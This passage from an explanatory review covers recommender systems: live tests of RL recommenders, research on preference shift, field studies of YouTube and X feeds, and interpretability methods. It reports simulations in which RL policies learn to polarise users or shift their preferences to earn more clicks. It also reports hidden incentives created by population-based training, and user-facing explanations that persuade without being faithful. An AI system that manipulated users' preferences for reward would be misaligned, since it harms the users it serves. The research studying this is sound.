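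JD.com tested the model on its homepage with 10 percent of traffic for each version. The model without reinforcement learning increased clicks by 8.5 percent and transactions by 7.3 percent over the existing system. With reinforcement learning, the gains were 9.5 and 8.7 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from switching to a generative model, as it did in the first live test of OneRec. JD.com has since fully deployed the version with reinforcement learning.

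*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) gives a rare account of a failed live test. On a large commercial platform, GRPO combined with supervised training improved some of the reward model's scores, but user engagement didn't change significantly in two weeks of live testing in March. The engineers then restricted GRPO's updates to examples where the reward model seemed reliable. In a second test, this version raised the click-through rate by 0.27 percent and two measures of item views by 0.43 and 0.35 percent, all statistically significant. The two tests ran in different weeks, each against its own control group, so they don't compare the methods directly.

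## Whether recommenders change what users want

A policy trained to increase later rewards can do so by changing what users want as well as by finding videos that suit them. When recommendations change what someone wants, researchers call this a preference shift.

One concern is that reinforcement learning will train recommenders to shift what users want. Recommendations affect what people want later, and some wants are easier to satisfy than others. People with easily satisfied wants engage more, so an objective that counts later rewards also rewards a policy for moving people towards those wants. Training can therefore produce a policy that does this, even if no engineer intended it.

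### How strong the argument is

Hardly anyone disputes that content influences people to some degree. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which changing what people saw altered their behaviour, moods, beliefs and preferences. People disagree about how large these effects are on real platforms and how long they last.

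Carroll and colleagues also give two reasons why some preferences would produce more engagement than others. A platform may have more content for some tastes, and people with one strong taste may engage more than people with many mild ones. Both reasons seem plausible but are hard to measure, because keen users differ from casual ones in other ways.

Training on a many-step objective can credit a recommendation for changing a user's taste, but only if the change raises rewards within the period the objective covers. A change that takes months to raise rewards gets no direct credit in YouTube's REINFORCE system, which counted a few hours of rewards, or in OneRec, which scores one video at a time.

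The last part of the argument is the least certain. A policy can learn to change people's tastes only if the logs include people whose tastes changed after certain recommendations, and if the effect is large enough to distinguish from noise. The argument shows that an incentive to change tastes can exist, but it doesn't show that any platform's model has learned to do this.

### A simulation in which polarising people pays

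In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) built a small simulation in which a policy acts on the incentive to change users' opinions. They call this behaviour user tampering. In their causal diagram, a recommendation can affect reward by changing the user's hidden opinions, which then affect later clicks.

The system recommends 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Each simulated user has a probability of clicking on posts from each source. The "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing posts and 0.1 for the others. Seeing a post from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. The training algorithm, Q-learning, receives only the numbers of posts shown and clicked.

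In roughly the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, the trained policy showed left-wing and centrist posts, and the clicks revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked. For the rest of the session it showed left-wing posts, which the users now liked more than before. The policy did the reverse for right-wing users, but it showed centrist users what they already liked, because nothing it could show would make them click more.

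A rough calculation shows why showing right-wing posts first can bring more clicks from a strong-left user. A user who sees only left-wing posts clicks on 12 of 30 on average. If the user clicks on right-wing posts with probability 0.1, and seeing eight of them raises the probability of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.4 to 0.75, showing those eight first brings an average of $8 \times 0.1 + 22 \times 0.75 = 17.3$ clicks. Once a one-step policy had identified the user's leaning, it would show only left-wing posts, and in this simulation the user's opinions would not change.

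Kasirzadeh and Evans based the polarising effect on studies of social media users who saw many posts from the other side, but simplified it heavily. They chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy, whereas a deep network might not find the strategy.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the policy with a simple baseline that recommended at random for ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best, and the baseline earned similar rewards. They find this worrying, because training kept converging on the polarising policy when one that tampered less would have done about as well. The result can also be reassuring, because if tampering adds so little reward, a platform could give it up without losing much. The baseline isn't entirely free of tampering, though, since about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side.

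### Shifts that nobody rewards

A system can also change people without any credit for doing so. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a model in which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. A person's preferences $p$ and an item $q$ are both vectors of length one, and after seeing the item the person's preferences become

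$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t \cdot q)\,q$$

where $\eta$ sets how impressionable the person is and the result is scaled back to length one.

Suppose someone's interest in baking is 0.6 and in football 0.8, and $\eta$ is 0.1. A system that always shows what the person currently likes best will show football. After 20 football clips, interest in baking has fallen to 0.11 and interest in football has risen to 0.99. The person's interests narrow even though the system selects clips only by current interest. Jiang and colleagues found a similar narrowing in their simulated feedback loops.

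In this model, the system needs little information about what people like. If it shows the same person 20 baking clips instead, their interest in baking rises to 0.98. Dean and Morgenstern prove that repeatedly recommending any one item the person mildly likes eventually yields close to the maximum reward. They conclude that maximising enjoyment is an almost trivial goal here, and that keeping preferences stable is more interesting.

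That is possible if the catalogue is varied enough. In the example, alternating between baking and football multiplies both interests by the same amount, so the person's interests return to 0.6 and 0.8 after each pair of clips. Dean and Morgenstern give a general method for choosing such mixtures, and conditions under which a system can first learn a person's preferences from their reactions.

The model leaves out friends, news and everything else that changes people's minds, as well as boredom, which would push people away from whatever they had just seen too much of. But it shows why one-step training doesn't guarantee stable preferences. A one-step system drifts towards whatever people already respond to, while a many-step policy can recommend items that get fewer clicks now, as in the polarising simulation, to shift people's preferences so that they click more later.

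### How training details can restore the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a one-step objective can fail to prevent a recommender from changing its users, though engineers might still prefer one on the grounds that it doesn't reward such changes. The paper calls an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner wouldn't learn to follow it, even with unlimited capacity and training. For example, a news recommender would score better if its users became more predictable, but a one-step learner gets no information about how its choices change its users.

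The researchers tested this with a game that an agent plays against its own past choices. In each round the agent either defects or cooperates. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. An agent with a discount factor of zero ignores future rewards, so it should defect every time, and plain REINFORCE learned to do so.

The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning rates and other settings, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happen to cooperate get more reward over time, so the copying spreads cooperation even though each learner optimizes only immediate reward. Cooperation spread most when populations were large and copying was frequent.

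Q-learning with a discount factor of zero failed even though it had no such outer process. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. An agent mostly earns −0.5 per round if it sticks with defection and 0 if it sticks with cooperation. The agent's estimates therefore mix up the effect of its current choice with that of its recent choices, which can make cooperation look as good as defection.

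Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing a topic increases people's interest in it, and where people visit less if the top story bores them. The recommender was an ordinary classifier that predicted clicks, with no reinforcement learning. Over 20 trials, adding population-based training made its accuracy rise faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in learners that were more than 60 percent accurate, so a test on a weak model might miss it.

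The proposed remedy is to rotate learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none benefits from the changes it caused. This worked in the simple games but not on the simulated news site.

A platform may do something similar to population-based training when it runs several models on separate groups of users for weeks and launches the one that gets the most engagement. If a model did well partly because it had changed its users, this selection would favour the change, whatever discount factor the engineers had set. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this case, and a platform makes far fewer selections than their algorithm did, so the effect could be much weaker.

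### Predicting a shift before launch

Carroll and colleagues propose that platforms predict how a new policy would change people before they deploy it. Their method starts from ordinary logs of the items each person saw and chose. A neural network reads a person's history and outputs a probability for each set of preferences the person might now have. A fixed formula converts these preferences into a prediction of the next choice:

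$$P(\text{choose } x) \propto P(x \text{ in slate})\; e^{\beta\, x \cdot u}$$

Here $u$ is the person's preferences, and $\beta$ sets how consistently they pick what they like. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones. Engineers can then find out what a new policy would do by letting it choose items for a simulated person, having the network predict the reaction, adding the reaction to the history, and repeating.

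Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so the researchers tested the method on simulated users. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Preferences drifted towards tastes that users expected the feed to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic model of how people choose their preferences. Users chose more consistently near 80 degrees, and even more so near 270, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. The researchers trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. It predicted users' next preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules, even when the formula for how users choose was somewhat wrong.

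The researchers then trained several policies on these users. The reinforcement learning policy moved almost everyone's preferences into one small region of the circle, and a one-step policy did the same to a lesser degree. To estimate how preferences would have moved anyway, the researchers gave users random recommendations. Those users' preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

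Carroll and colleagues scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. They trained the penalised policies to maximise the sum of all three scores instead of the first alone.

| Items scored by | One-step | Reinforcement learning | One-step, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
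|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but it did so by recommending items that, on balance, users would not have wanted at the start. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than the ordinary one-step policy achieved. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a platform seems very unlikely to accept it voluntarily.

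These figures come from policies trained on the true simulated users. A platform would have to train and test on the learned model instead. When the researchers did this, the penalised policy still scored higher, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36. But the learned model estimated the unpenalised policy's total at 7.17, more than twice the true value. The estimates ranked the two policies correctly, but a platform that relied on a fixed safety threshold could have approved the worse one.

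The penalised policy's total is high partly because training maximised that same sum. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that shifting users' preferences would benefit the recommender, and they note that this won't be true in every real setting. The experiment adds a method that needs only the kind of data platforms already have, although someone must still supply a formula for how people choose.

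### When a shift is manipulation

People's tastes change often, and many are glad when they do. A feed that gets someone interested in pottery has changed their preferences. Deciding whether such a change counts as manipulation requires a further test, and the researchers above use different ones.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a policy exploits user tampering if the same training would have led to a different recommendation in a world where recommendations can't change what people want. This definition covers the polarising strategy, but it also covers a policy that shows the first episode of a baking series because people who watch it come to love baking, which few would call manipulation.

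Carroll and colleagues compare people's preferences under a recommender with those they would have developed without its influence. Ideally, the baseline would be the preferences of someone who could view the entire catalogue and choose freely. Random recommendations are a practical but poor substitute because they reflect what the catalogue contains. If most uploads are celebrity gossip, the method would count a shift towards gossip as "natural". It would also penalise a feed for finding pottery videos that random recommendations would have missed, and Carroll and colleagues accept that it will flag some harmless policies.

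Dean and Morgenstern reward a system for keeping people as they are, which treats every change as a failure. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss a related proposal to reward a policy according to a fixed model of what the user wanted at the start. This removes the incentive to change people, but someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting a feed based on their old interests.

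Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove a recommender's incentive to change people without giving it an incentive to keep them the same. People could then still change their minds because of good arguments or evidence. This approach seems to best fit the ordinary meaning of manipulation, which depends as much on how a change happens as on its result. It also avoids deciding which preferences are better. Asking people whether they approve of a change is not decisive, because the change itself may have affected their answer.

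Click logs contain almost nothing about what caused a change in a user's behavior. The same rise in football viewing could come from a persuasive documentary, a World Cup, or a feed that stopped showing anything else. Field studies have mostly addressed the simpler question of whether feeds influence people at all, usually in politics.

### Separating the algorithm from the user on YouTube

A person's viewing history mixes what they wanted with what YouTube offered them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to separate the two. They selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, covering October 2021 to December 2022. Of these histories, 32 were centrist and 93 belonged to a far-right group that makes up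 about 1 percent of all histories.

For each history, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the real person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, one picked recommendations at random from the sidebar, and one picked them at random from the homepage. Including repetitions, this produced 1,304 viewing paths.

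The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the number of far-right videos in the first half. Recommendations from the homepage were the most moderate. In a second experiment, some bots switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, regardless of how many far-right videos the bot had watched. They stayed on the homepage for longer, especially when the bot had watched more far-right videos.

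This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations in that period pulled typical viewers towards the far right. It is weaker evidence about whether recommendations change preferences, because the comparison was based on the history of a real person who may already have spent years on YouTube. If earlier recommendations had helped form that person's tastes, the effect would appear in the study as the person's own choice. The bots also have no opinions to change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues add that YouTube made major changes to its algorithm in 2019, so the findings don't apply to earlier versions.

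### Experiments on people's attitudes

To find out whether recommendations change opinions, researchers have to vary what real people see. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube and made its recommendations more partisan for some people. They detected no polarising effect on attitudes. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average before answering the survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania, so the result is weak evidence about people who watch partisan videos every evening for a year.

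Studies of real feeds last longer. During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these people used the platforms less and saw quite different political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes didn't detectably change.

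Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo its earlier effects. In summer 2023, without X's involvement, they paid active American users of the platform to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from that of switching it off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who kept the feed they already had.

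| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

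All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off are. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of the range past about 5 percent of other people. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 25.2 percent considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed with the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

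A browser extension recorded what both feeds would show. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1 percent compared with 14.6) and of posts by political activists (27.3 compared with 21.5), but a smaller share of posts by news organisations (11.3 compared with 26.7). People who switched to the algorithm also followed more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Because people keep following these accounts, turning the algorithm off doesn't restore the feed they had before.

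This mechanism could explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiment found no change. Its users had already had an algorithmic feed for years, so removing it may have come too late. But people who choose a chronological feed on X are older and more educated than those who keep the default, and they use X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for such differences, though they can't rule out that people who pick their own feed settings also react differently to new content.

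The experiment showed changes in the opinions people expressed and the accounts they followed, but not that X gained from these changes or that people would object to them. It covered one platform in one summer, and X has since replaced its ranking model.

### Where reinforcement learning comes in

Of the platforms in these studies, only YouTube was publicly known to use reinforcement learning to recommend content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues audited its whole recommender, not the learned policy alone. Facebook's documented use of reinforcement learning was in notifications, which the feed experiment didn't test, and X's 2023 code ranked posts by a weighted sum. Liu and colleagues set the slant of the recommendations themselves in their experiments, so no policy was learning which videos would change participants' minds.

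The clearest field evidence that a feed can shift attitudes therefore comes from a system not known to use reinforcement learning. It supports the first claim in the argument, that recommendations affect what people think and choose later, and fits the models in which one-step systems also change people's preferences. It does not show whether a many-step policy would change them more, as it did in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues.

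None of these field studies compares a feed trained with reinforcement learning to an otherwise identical feed trained without it. YouTube's SlateQ test and Kuaishou's test of the discount factor came close to this comparison, but their published results don't cover whether users' interests changed.

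## Why the model's reasons are hard to read

Engineers can look up every parameter in a recommendation model, but there can be billions of them, all unlabeled, so it is hard to tell from them whether the model has learned to change people's interests. An engineer might want to know why the system showed a certain video to a certain person, what the model has learned in general, or why this week's version recommends different videos from last week's. These questions are hard to answer for different reasons, and a method that answers one may not help with the others.

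### Why this video for this person

If a ranker scores a post by adding up weighted predictions of what the user will do, the score partly explains the post's rank. X gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5, so a post with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 5 percent chance of a reply gets 0.05 points from the like and 0.25 from the reply. If that post ranks highly, it is mainly because of the predicted chance of a reply.

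Finding out why the model expects a reply is much harder. Its prediction depends largely on the embeddings of the post and its author, which partly record earlier reactions. They can show that people with histories like the user's replied to this author, but not whether the author was funny, wrong or insulting.

The ranker also determines only part of what a user sees. If someone is shown a mediocre baking video, the retrieval network may have missed all the better ones, or a later rule may have moved them down. An explanation of the ranker's score would not reveal either cause.

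With reinforcement learning, even the partial answer can be unavailable. In the earlier example of a critic, only 0.6 of clip B's value of 2.46 came from the clip itself. The critic outputs only the total, so an engineer can't tell from it which later rewards are included. No present feature of clip B explains the score, because most of it depends on what people did after similar clips and what the system showed them next. A policy trained with REINFORCE outputs only probabilities, not a forecast, and those probabilities also depend on the logs and the importance weights.

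### What the model has learned

The dimensions of an embedding have no names and often no fixed meaning. In the earlier retrieval example, a user at (0.6, 0.8) and a post at (0.8, 0.6) had a score of 0.96. Rotating every vector in the system by 45 degrees moves the user to (−0.14, 0.99) and the post to (0.14, 0.99), but leaves every score unchanged. The user and the post had the same sign in the first dimension before the rotation and have opposite signs after it, so that dimension has no fixed meaning in such a system.

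Semantic IDs are harder to read than their limited set of tokens suggests. *Not All Branches Are Equal* (2026) tested whether each token has a meaning of its own by comparing pairs of items that share only the first of four tokens with pairs that share only the last three. It concludes that the IDs work like paths in a tree, where a token's meaning depends on the tokens before it. The same second token might separate cakes from bread in one branch and sports highlights from interviews in another.

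### Why a new version behaves differently

Two versions of a model can make different predictions even if both are accurate. The share of cases in which their predictions differ is called predictive churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that is right 90 percent of the time and a successor that is right 91 percent of the time. The two disagree on 1 percent of cases if the new model only corrects old mistakes, and on 19 percent if they have no mistakes in common. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) points out that engineers can't tell from test accuracy where in this range their models fall.

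Even with the same data and settings, training a model twice can give very different results, according to *On the Factory Floor* (2022), a paper on industrial advertising models. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (2022) says that two copies of a model with the same average error can differ widely on individual cases. On a live platform, the copies would recommend different items and collect different data, which would gradually widen the gap between them.

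An operator who sees a change after retraining therefore can't assume that users' behaviour caused it. Training several copies on the same data would show how much they differ by chance, but this is expensive for a large model. If the parameters change every few minutes, the version that made a disputed recommendation may be gone before anyone investigates, unless the platform saved a copy.

### Attribution and ablation

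The simplest way to investigate a single recommendation is ablation, removing part of the input and measuring how the score changes. This can mislead when inputs overlap. Suppose a person has watched two baking clips, and either one is enough to give a cake video a score of 0.6. With neither, the score is 0.1. Removing just one clip leaves the score at 0.6, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither matters.

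Attribution methods divide the credit for a model's output among its inputs. SHAP is based on Shapley values, which average what each input adds over all possible orders of adding the inputs. In the example, whichever baking clip comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25. LIME fits a simple linear model to the recommender's behaviour for inputs close to one case.

In *From Top-1 to Top-K*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on a matrix factorization model by deleting a tenth of a person's history at a time and checking whether a recommended item stayed in the top five. On film data, when they started with the items that a method called LXR rated most important, the recommendation stayed in the top five for an average of 15 percent of the steps. It stayed for 53 percent when they started with the least important, so LXR had clearly found items that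 mattered. On fashion data, where people had only about five items in their histories, the corresponding figures for a version of LIME were 16.8 and 17.2 percent, hardly better than chance.

A good attribution shows which inputs the score depends on, but not what the model has learned about them. If the most important input is an author's ID, for example, the engineer still doesn't know what about the author matters.

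### Changing a person's history

A counterfactual explanation lists past actions without which the system would not have made the recommendation. "You would not have seen this cake video if you hadn't watched these two clips" is easy to understand and check. Nguyen and colleagues tested such explanations for 500 users per data set by deleting the listed actions and checking whether the recommendation dropped out of the top five. The table shows how often it did, with the average number of deletions in brackets.

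| | Fashion (5 items per history) | Films (95) | Yahoo (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRINCE | 26% (0.5) | 11% (9.0) | 19% (4.5) |
| ACCENT | 19% (0.5) | 15% (1.0) | 23% (0.9) |
| LXR | 70% (1.9) | 76% (10.8) | 65% (2.5) |

ACCENT's explanations of film recommendations are short and usually wrong. LXR's are right about three times in four, but a list of eleven films is hard to turn into a reason. For recommenders that use the whole network of users and items, the most effective explanation methods deleted tens of thousands of interactions per explanation on the two larger data sets. That is far more than one person's history, so most of each explanation consisted of other people's behaviour.

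Even a correct counterfactual describes only what this model would do with a different input while its parameters stay fixed. If the person had really never watched those clips, the system would have shown them other videos afterwards and learned from their reactions. An edited history can also be unlike any real person's. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) tries to avoid this by looking for plausible changes.

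### Explanations that persuade

Platforms also write explanations for users, who can't test them by deleting half their history and seeing whether the recommendations change. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* cites evidence that explanations raise trust and satisfaction and make recommendations more persuasive. An explanation can have these effects even if it is false. For example, "Because you like baking" could persuade someone to watch a video that the system chose because it was popular in their city.

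An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. According to *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025), research on recommenders has focused on persuasion and satisfaction and often overlooked faithfulness. Some systems learn to write explanations by imitating customer reviews, and researchers then score the text by its similarity to real reviews. *FIRE* (2025) argues that these scores are a poor test of faithfulness. One of its examples of a generated explanation is "this is a great movie", which could describe almost any film.

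*Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) distinguishes between an explanation's faithfulness to the model and its faithfulness to the user's own reasons for choosing something. It tests faithfulness to the model by checking whether changes to the input that alter the prediction also alter the explanation. Someone may watch a cake video because a friend is getting married, while the model recommended it because of an old viewing habit, so an explanation can match one reason and miss the other.

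### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

To find out what a model has learned in general, researchers have borrowed a tool from work on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector from inside another model as a combination of a few features from a long list. Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, train it to minimise

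$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j h_j, \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W'h + b'$$

Here $x$ is the recommender's vector, $h$ is the list of feature strengths, and $\hat{x}$ is an approximation of $x$ rebuilt from the features. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises active features, so training favours features that represent patterns many users share. A shopper's vector might be rebuilt as 0.7 times a "dog lover" direction plus 0.3 times a "new parent" direction.

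In *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead kept only the eight strongest of 1,024 features and set the rest to zero. They applied this to four kinds of recommender that had learned only from IDs and user actions, without text. Some features still had obvious themes, such as gluten-free baking mixes, Star Trek films, Korean pop and restaurants in Nashville. Klenitskiy and colleagues found features for Japanese anime, films from the 1980s and the Star Wars series.

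A language model wrote descriptions of Wang and colleagues' features, then used each description to predict whether its feature would be active in ten new cases. Depending on the recommender and data set, 9 to 23 percent of the distinct descriptions gave correct predictions in at least eight of the ten cases. Three experts gave a sample of high-scoring descriptions an average of 3.89 out of 4 for relevance, but this rating does not cover the majority of descriptions, which failed the test.

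For one grocery recommender, 157 of 1,004 descriptions of the autoencoder's features passed, about 16 percent. When the researchers described the recommender's own 64 dimensions in the same way, 10 passed, also about 16 percent. The autoencoder produced a larger number of readable features here mainly because it had more features. Other evidence is more favourable to the autoencoder, since items that activated the same feature were much more alike than items that activated the same original dimension.

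Klenitskiy and colleagues measured how closely features correlated with film genres. The best feature for each genre had an average correlation of 0.44, ranging from 0.29 for crime to 0.71 for horror. The best original dimension averaged 0.20, although it was chosen from only 64 dimensions, while the best feature was chosen from 2,048. On average about 100 features were active at once, so the readable version of each vector used more numbers than the original 64.

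### Do the features exist in the model?

An autoencoder can produce a plausible list of themes without having found the right ones. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues tested this at Amazon with invented shoppers in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026). They defined 75 types of shopper and had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 people, each a mixture of two to six types. After they trained a recommender on these histories, the autoencoder recovered directions for 73 of the 75 types from the recommender's user embeddings, while ordinary clustering recovered about half. The autoencoder was less accurate about individuals. The average similarity between the estimated and true mixtures was 0.58, compared with 0.78 for the best possible linear method.

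The test shows that the method can work if people are mixtures of a few types, an assumption the researchers built into the data. The autoencoder tended to split one type among several features. In a simpler version of the test, merging similar features raised their typical correlation with the true types from about 0.35 to 0.70.

Korznikov and colleagues, whose work Kozaczuk and colleagues also discuss, found that in language models, autoencoders built on random directions can do as well as fully trained ones. In the shopper test, a similar baseline did about as well as the trained autoencoder only when it had many more features than dimensions. Wang and colleagues used 16 times as many features as dimensions and Klenitskiy and colleagues used 32 times as many, so a comparison with random directions would have made their results more convincing.

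The Amazon researchers searched real data from 5,027 American shoppers by typing descriptions of the people they wanted to find. Their lists of new parents and people who had recently moved contained about five times as many correct matches as random lists would. This is evidence that the features carry real information, but it also shows a privacy risk, because a platform could search for sensitive traits that nobody had disclosed. The researchers point out that engineers could use the same features to find and remove such information.

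### Editing the features

If a feature does what its name suggests, changing it should change the recommendations to match. Wang and colleagues multiplied one feature at a time by −10 or 10 and rebuilt the user's vector. The table shows the average share of top-ten lists that contained an item matching the feature's description.

| | Multiplied by −10 | Unchanged | Multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
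| Groceries | 9.3% | 30.1% | 43.2% |
| Films | 3.8% | 35.7% | 47.5% |
| Music | 11.2% | 23.3% | 32.3% |

The changes went in the predicted direction, and the share of lists matching other features changed by at most half a percentage point. But rebuilding the vector, even without an edit, reduced a standard measure of the same recommender's accuracy by 7 percent on films and 24 percent on music, so the features leave out information that the recommender uses.

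Klenitskiy and colleagues could fill a user's list with science fiction by setting one autoencoder feature to a high value. Moderate edits usually reduced accuracy by less than 10 percent, while extreme ones reduced it much more. They got similar control from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on genre labels. An autoencoder may therefore add little when engineers already have a label for what they want to change, but it can find patterns that nobody has labelled.

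These studies used small models and public data. Wang and colleagues' largest data set had about 180,000 users, and they left multi-stage industrial systems to future work. Vančura and Alves came closer to industrial practice in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions* (2026) by building sparse, partly readable embeddings into a production-grade model from the recommendation company Recombee. They made the embeddings up to ten times smaller without losing accuracy. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) mentions a live test of sparse embeddings with about 100 million items, but the purpose was compression.

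These three autoencoder studies all examined recommenders trained by supervised prediction. A policy trained with reinforcement learning might contain a feature for how easily a person's interests change, which an engineer worried about preference shifts would look for. The usual methods for naming features could easily miss it, because they rely on item titles and categories. Kozaczuk and colleagues note that features these titles and categories don't describe get low confidence scores, and they leave such features out of their searches. They also studied fixed snapshots, so it isn't clear how long a list of named features would stay accurate in a model that changes every day.

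### What outsiders can learn from X's code

Publishing the code lets outsiders look for a system's reasons themselves. X's 2026 releases show which posts the filters remove, which actions the ranker predicts, and how rules lower the scores of repeated authors and unfamiliar accounts. Until X published the weights, readers could tell that a block counted against a post and a reply counted for it, but not how much, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that X said it had left them out "for security reasons".

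Readers can still misunderstand a formula they can see. In a walkthrough of the January code, the blogger codepointer scored a controversial post by multiplying its total likes and blocks by hypothetical weights. The formula instead uses one viewer's predicted reactions. Published weights also go out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter had updated its 2023 file once before the institute analysed the release.

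Several experts considered the January release less informative than the 2023 one. The 2023 release included the weights, and Engadget reports that a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75 reposts. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that both releases were "redacted" and gave a false impression that outsiders could audit the system. He considers the new system more opaque because more of its decisions happen inside neural networks, where even X's engineers can't easily follow them. The difference is one of degree, since the 2023 ranker also relied on a neural network's predictions.

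Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, argues that the earlier code openly showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, while any such bias would now be hidden in the trained model. He also believes the model has learned to promote angry, right-wing content because it attracts reactions. That is possible, but nobody can confirm it from the code, because what the model promotes depends on the production version's parameters and training data. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University told Engadget that the training data was one of the things he most wanted to see.

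The new design also makes it harder to hide a hand-written rule that favours one account. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* (2026) recalls that critics described the 2023 release as tangled code with manual filters. In a system like that, such a rule can go unnoticed among thousands of others. When there are fewer rules, readers can check each one more thoroughly. This applies only to the published part of the system. A special case could still enter through an unpublished list or service, or through extra training examples in which users liked a certain account, and the model code would look the same.

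The small model that X released in May partly addresses the criticism, because researchers can now change a user's history and see how the ranking changes. But the production model is larger, so results from the small one are only weak evidence of what people see on X.

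## Why a new policy is hard to test

Engineers can't tell from a policy's parameters how people will react to its recommendations, so they have to test it. A new policy normally has to do well on old logs before any user sees it, and some teams also run it in a simulator. Engineers then test it on a share of real users. A policy that passes may still behave differently once everyone has it.

### Accuracy on old logs

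The usual offline test hides part of a log, trains a model on the rest, and measures how high the model ranks the hidden items. It normally counts every item without recorded feedback as irrelevant, as *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) points out. If a model recommends a pottery video that the old system never showed, this counts as a mistake, even if the user would have loved the video. Popular videos are safer choices because the old system gave many people the chance to click on them. The test therefore largely rewards agreement with the old system, so it is a poor way to judge a policy meant to make better recommendations than that system.

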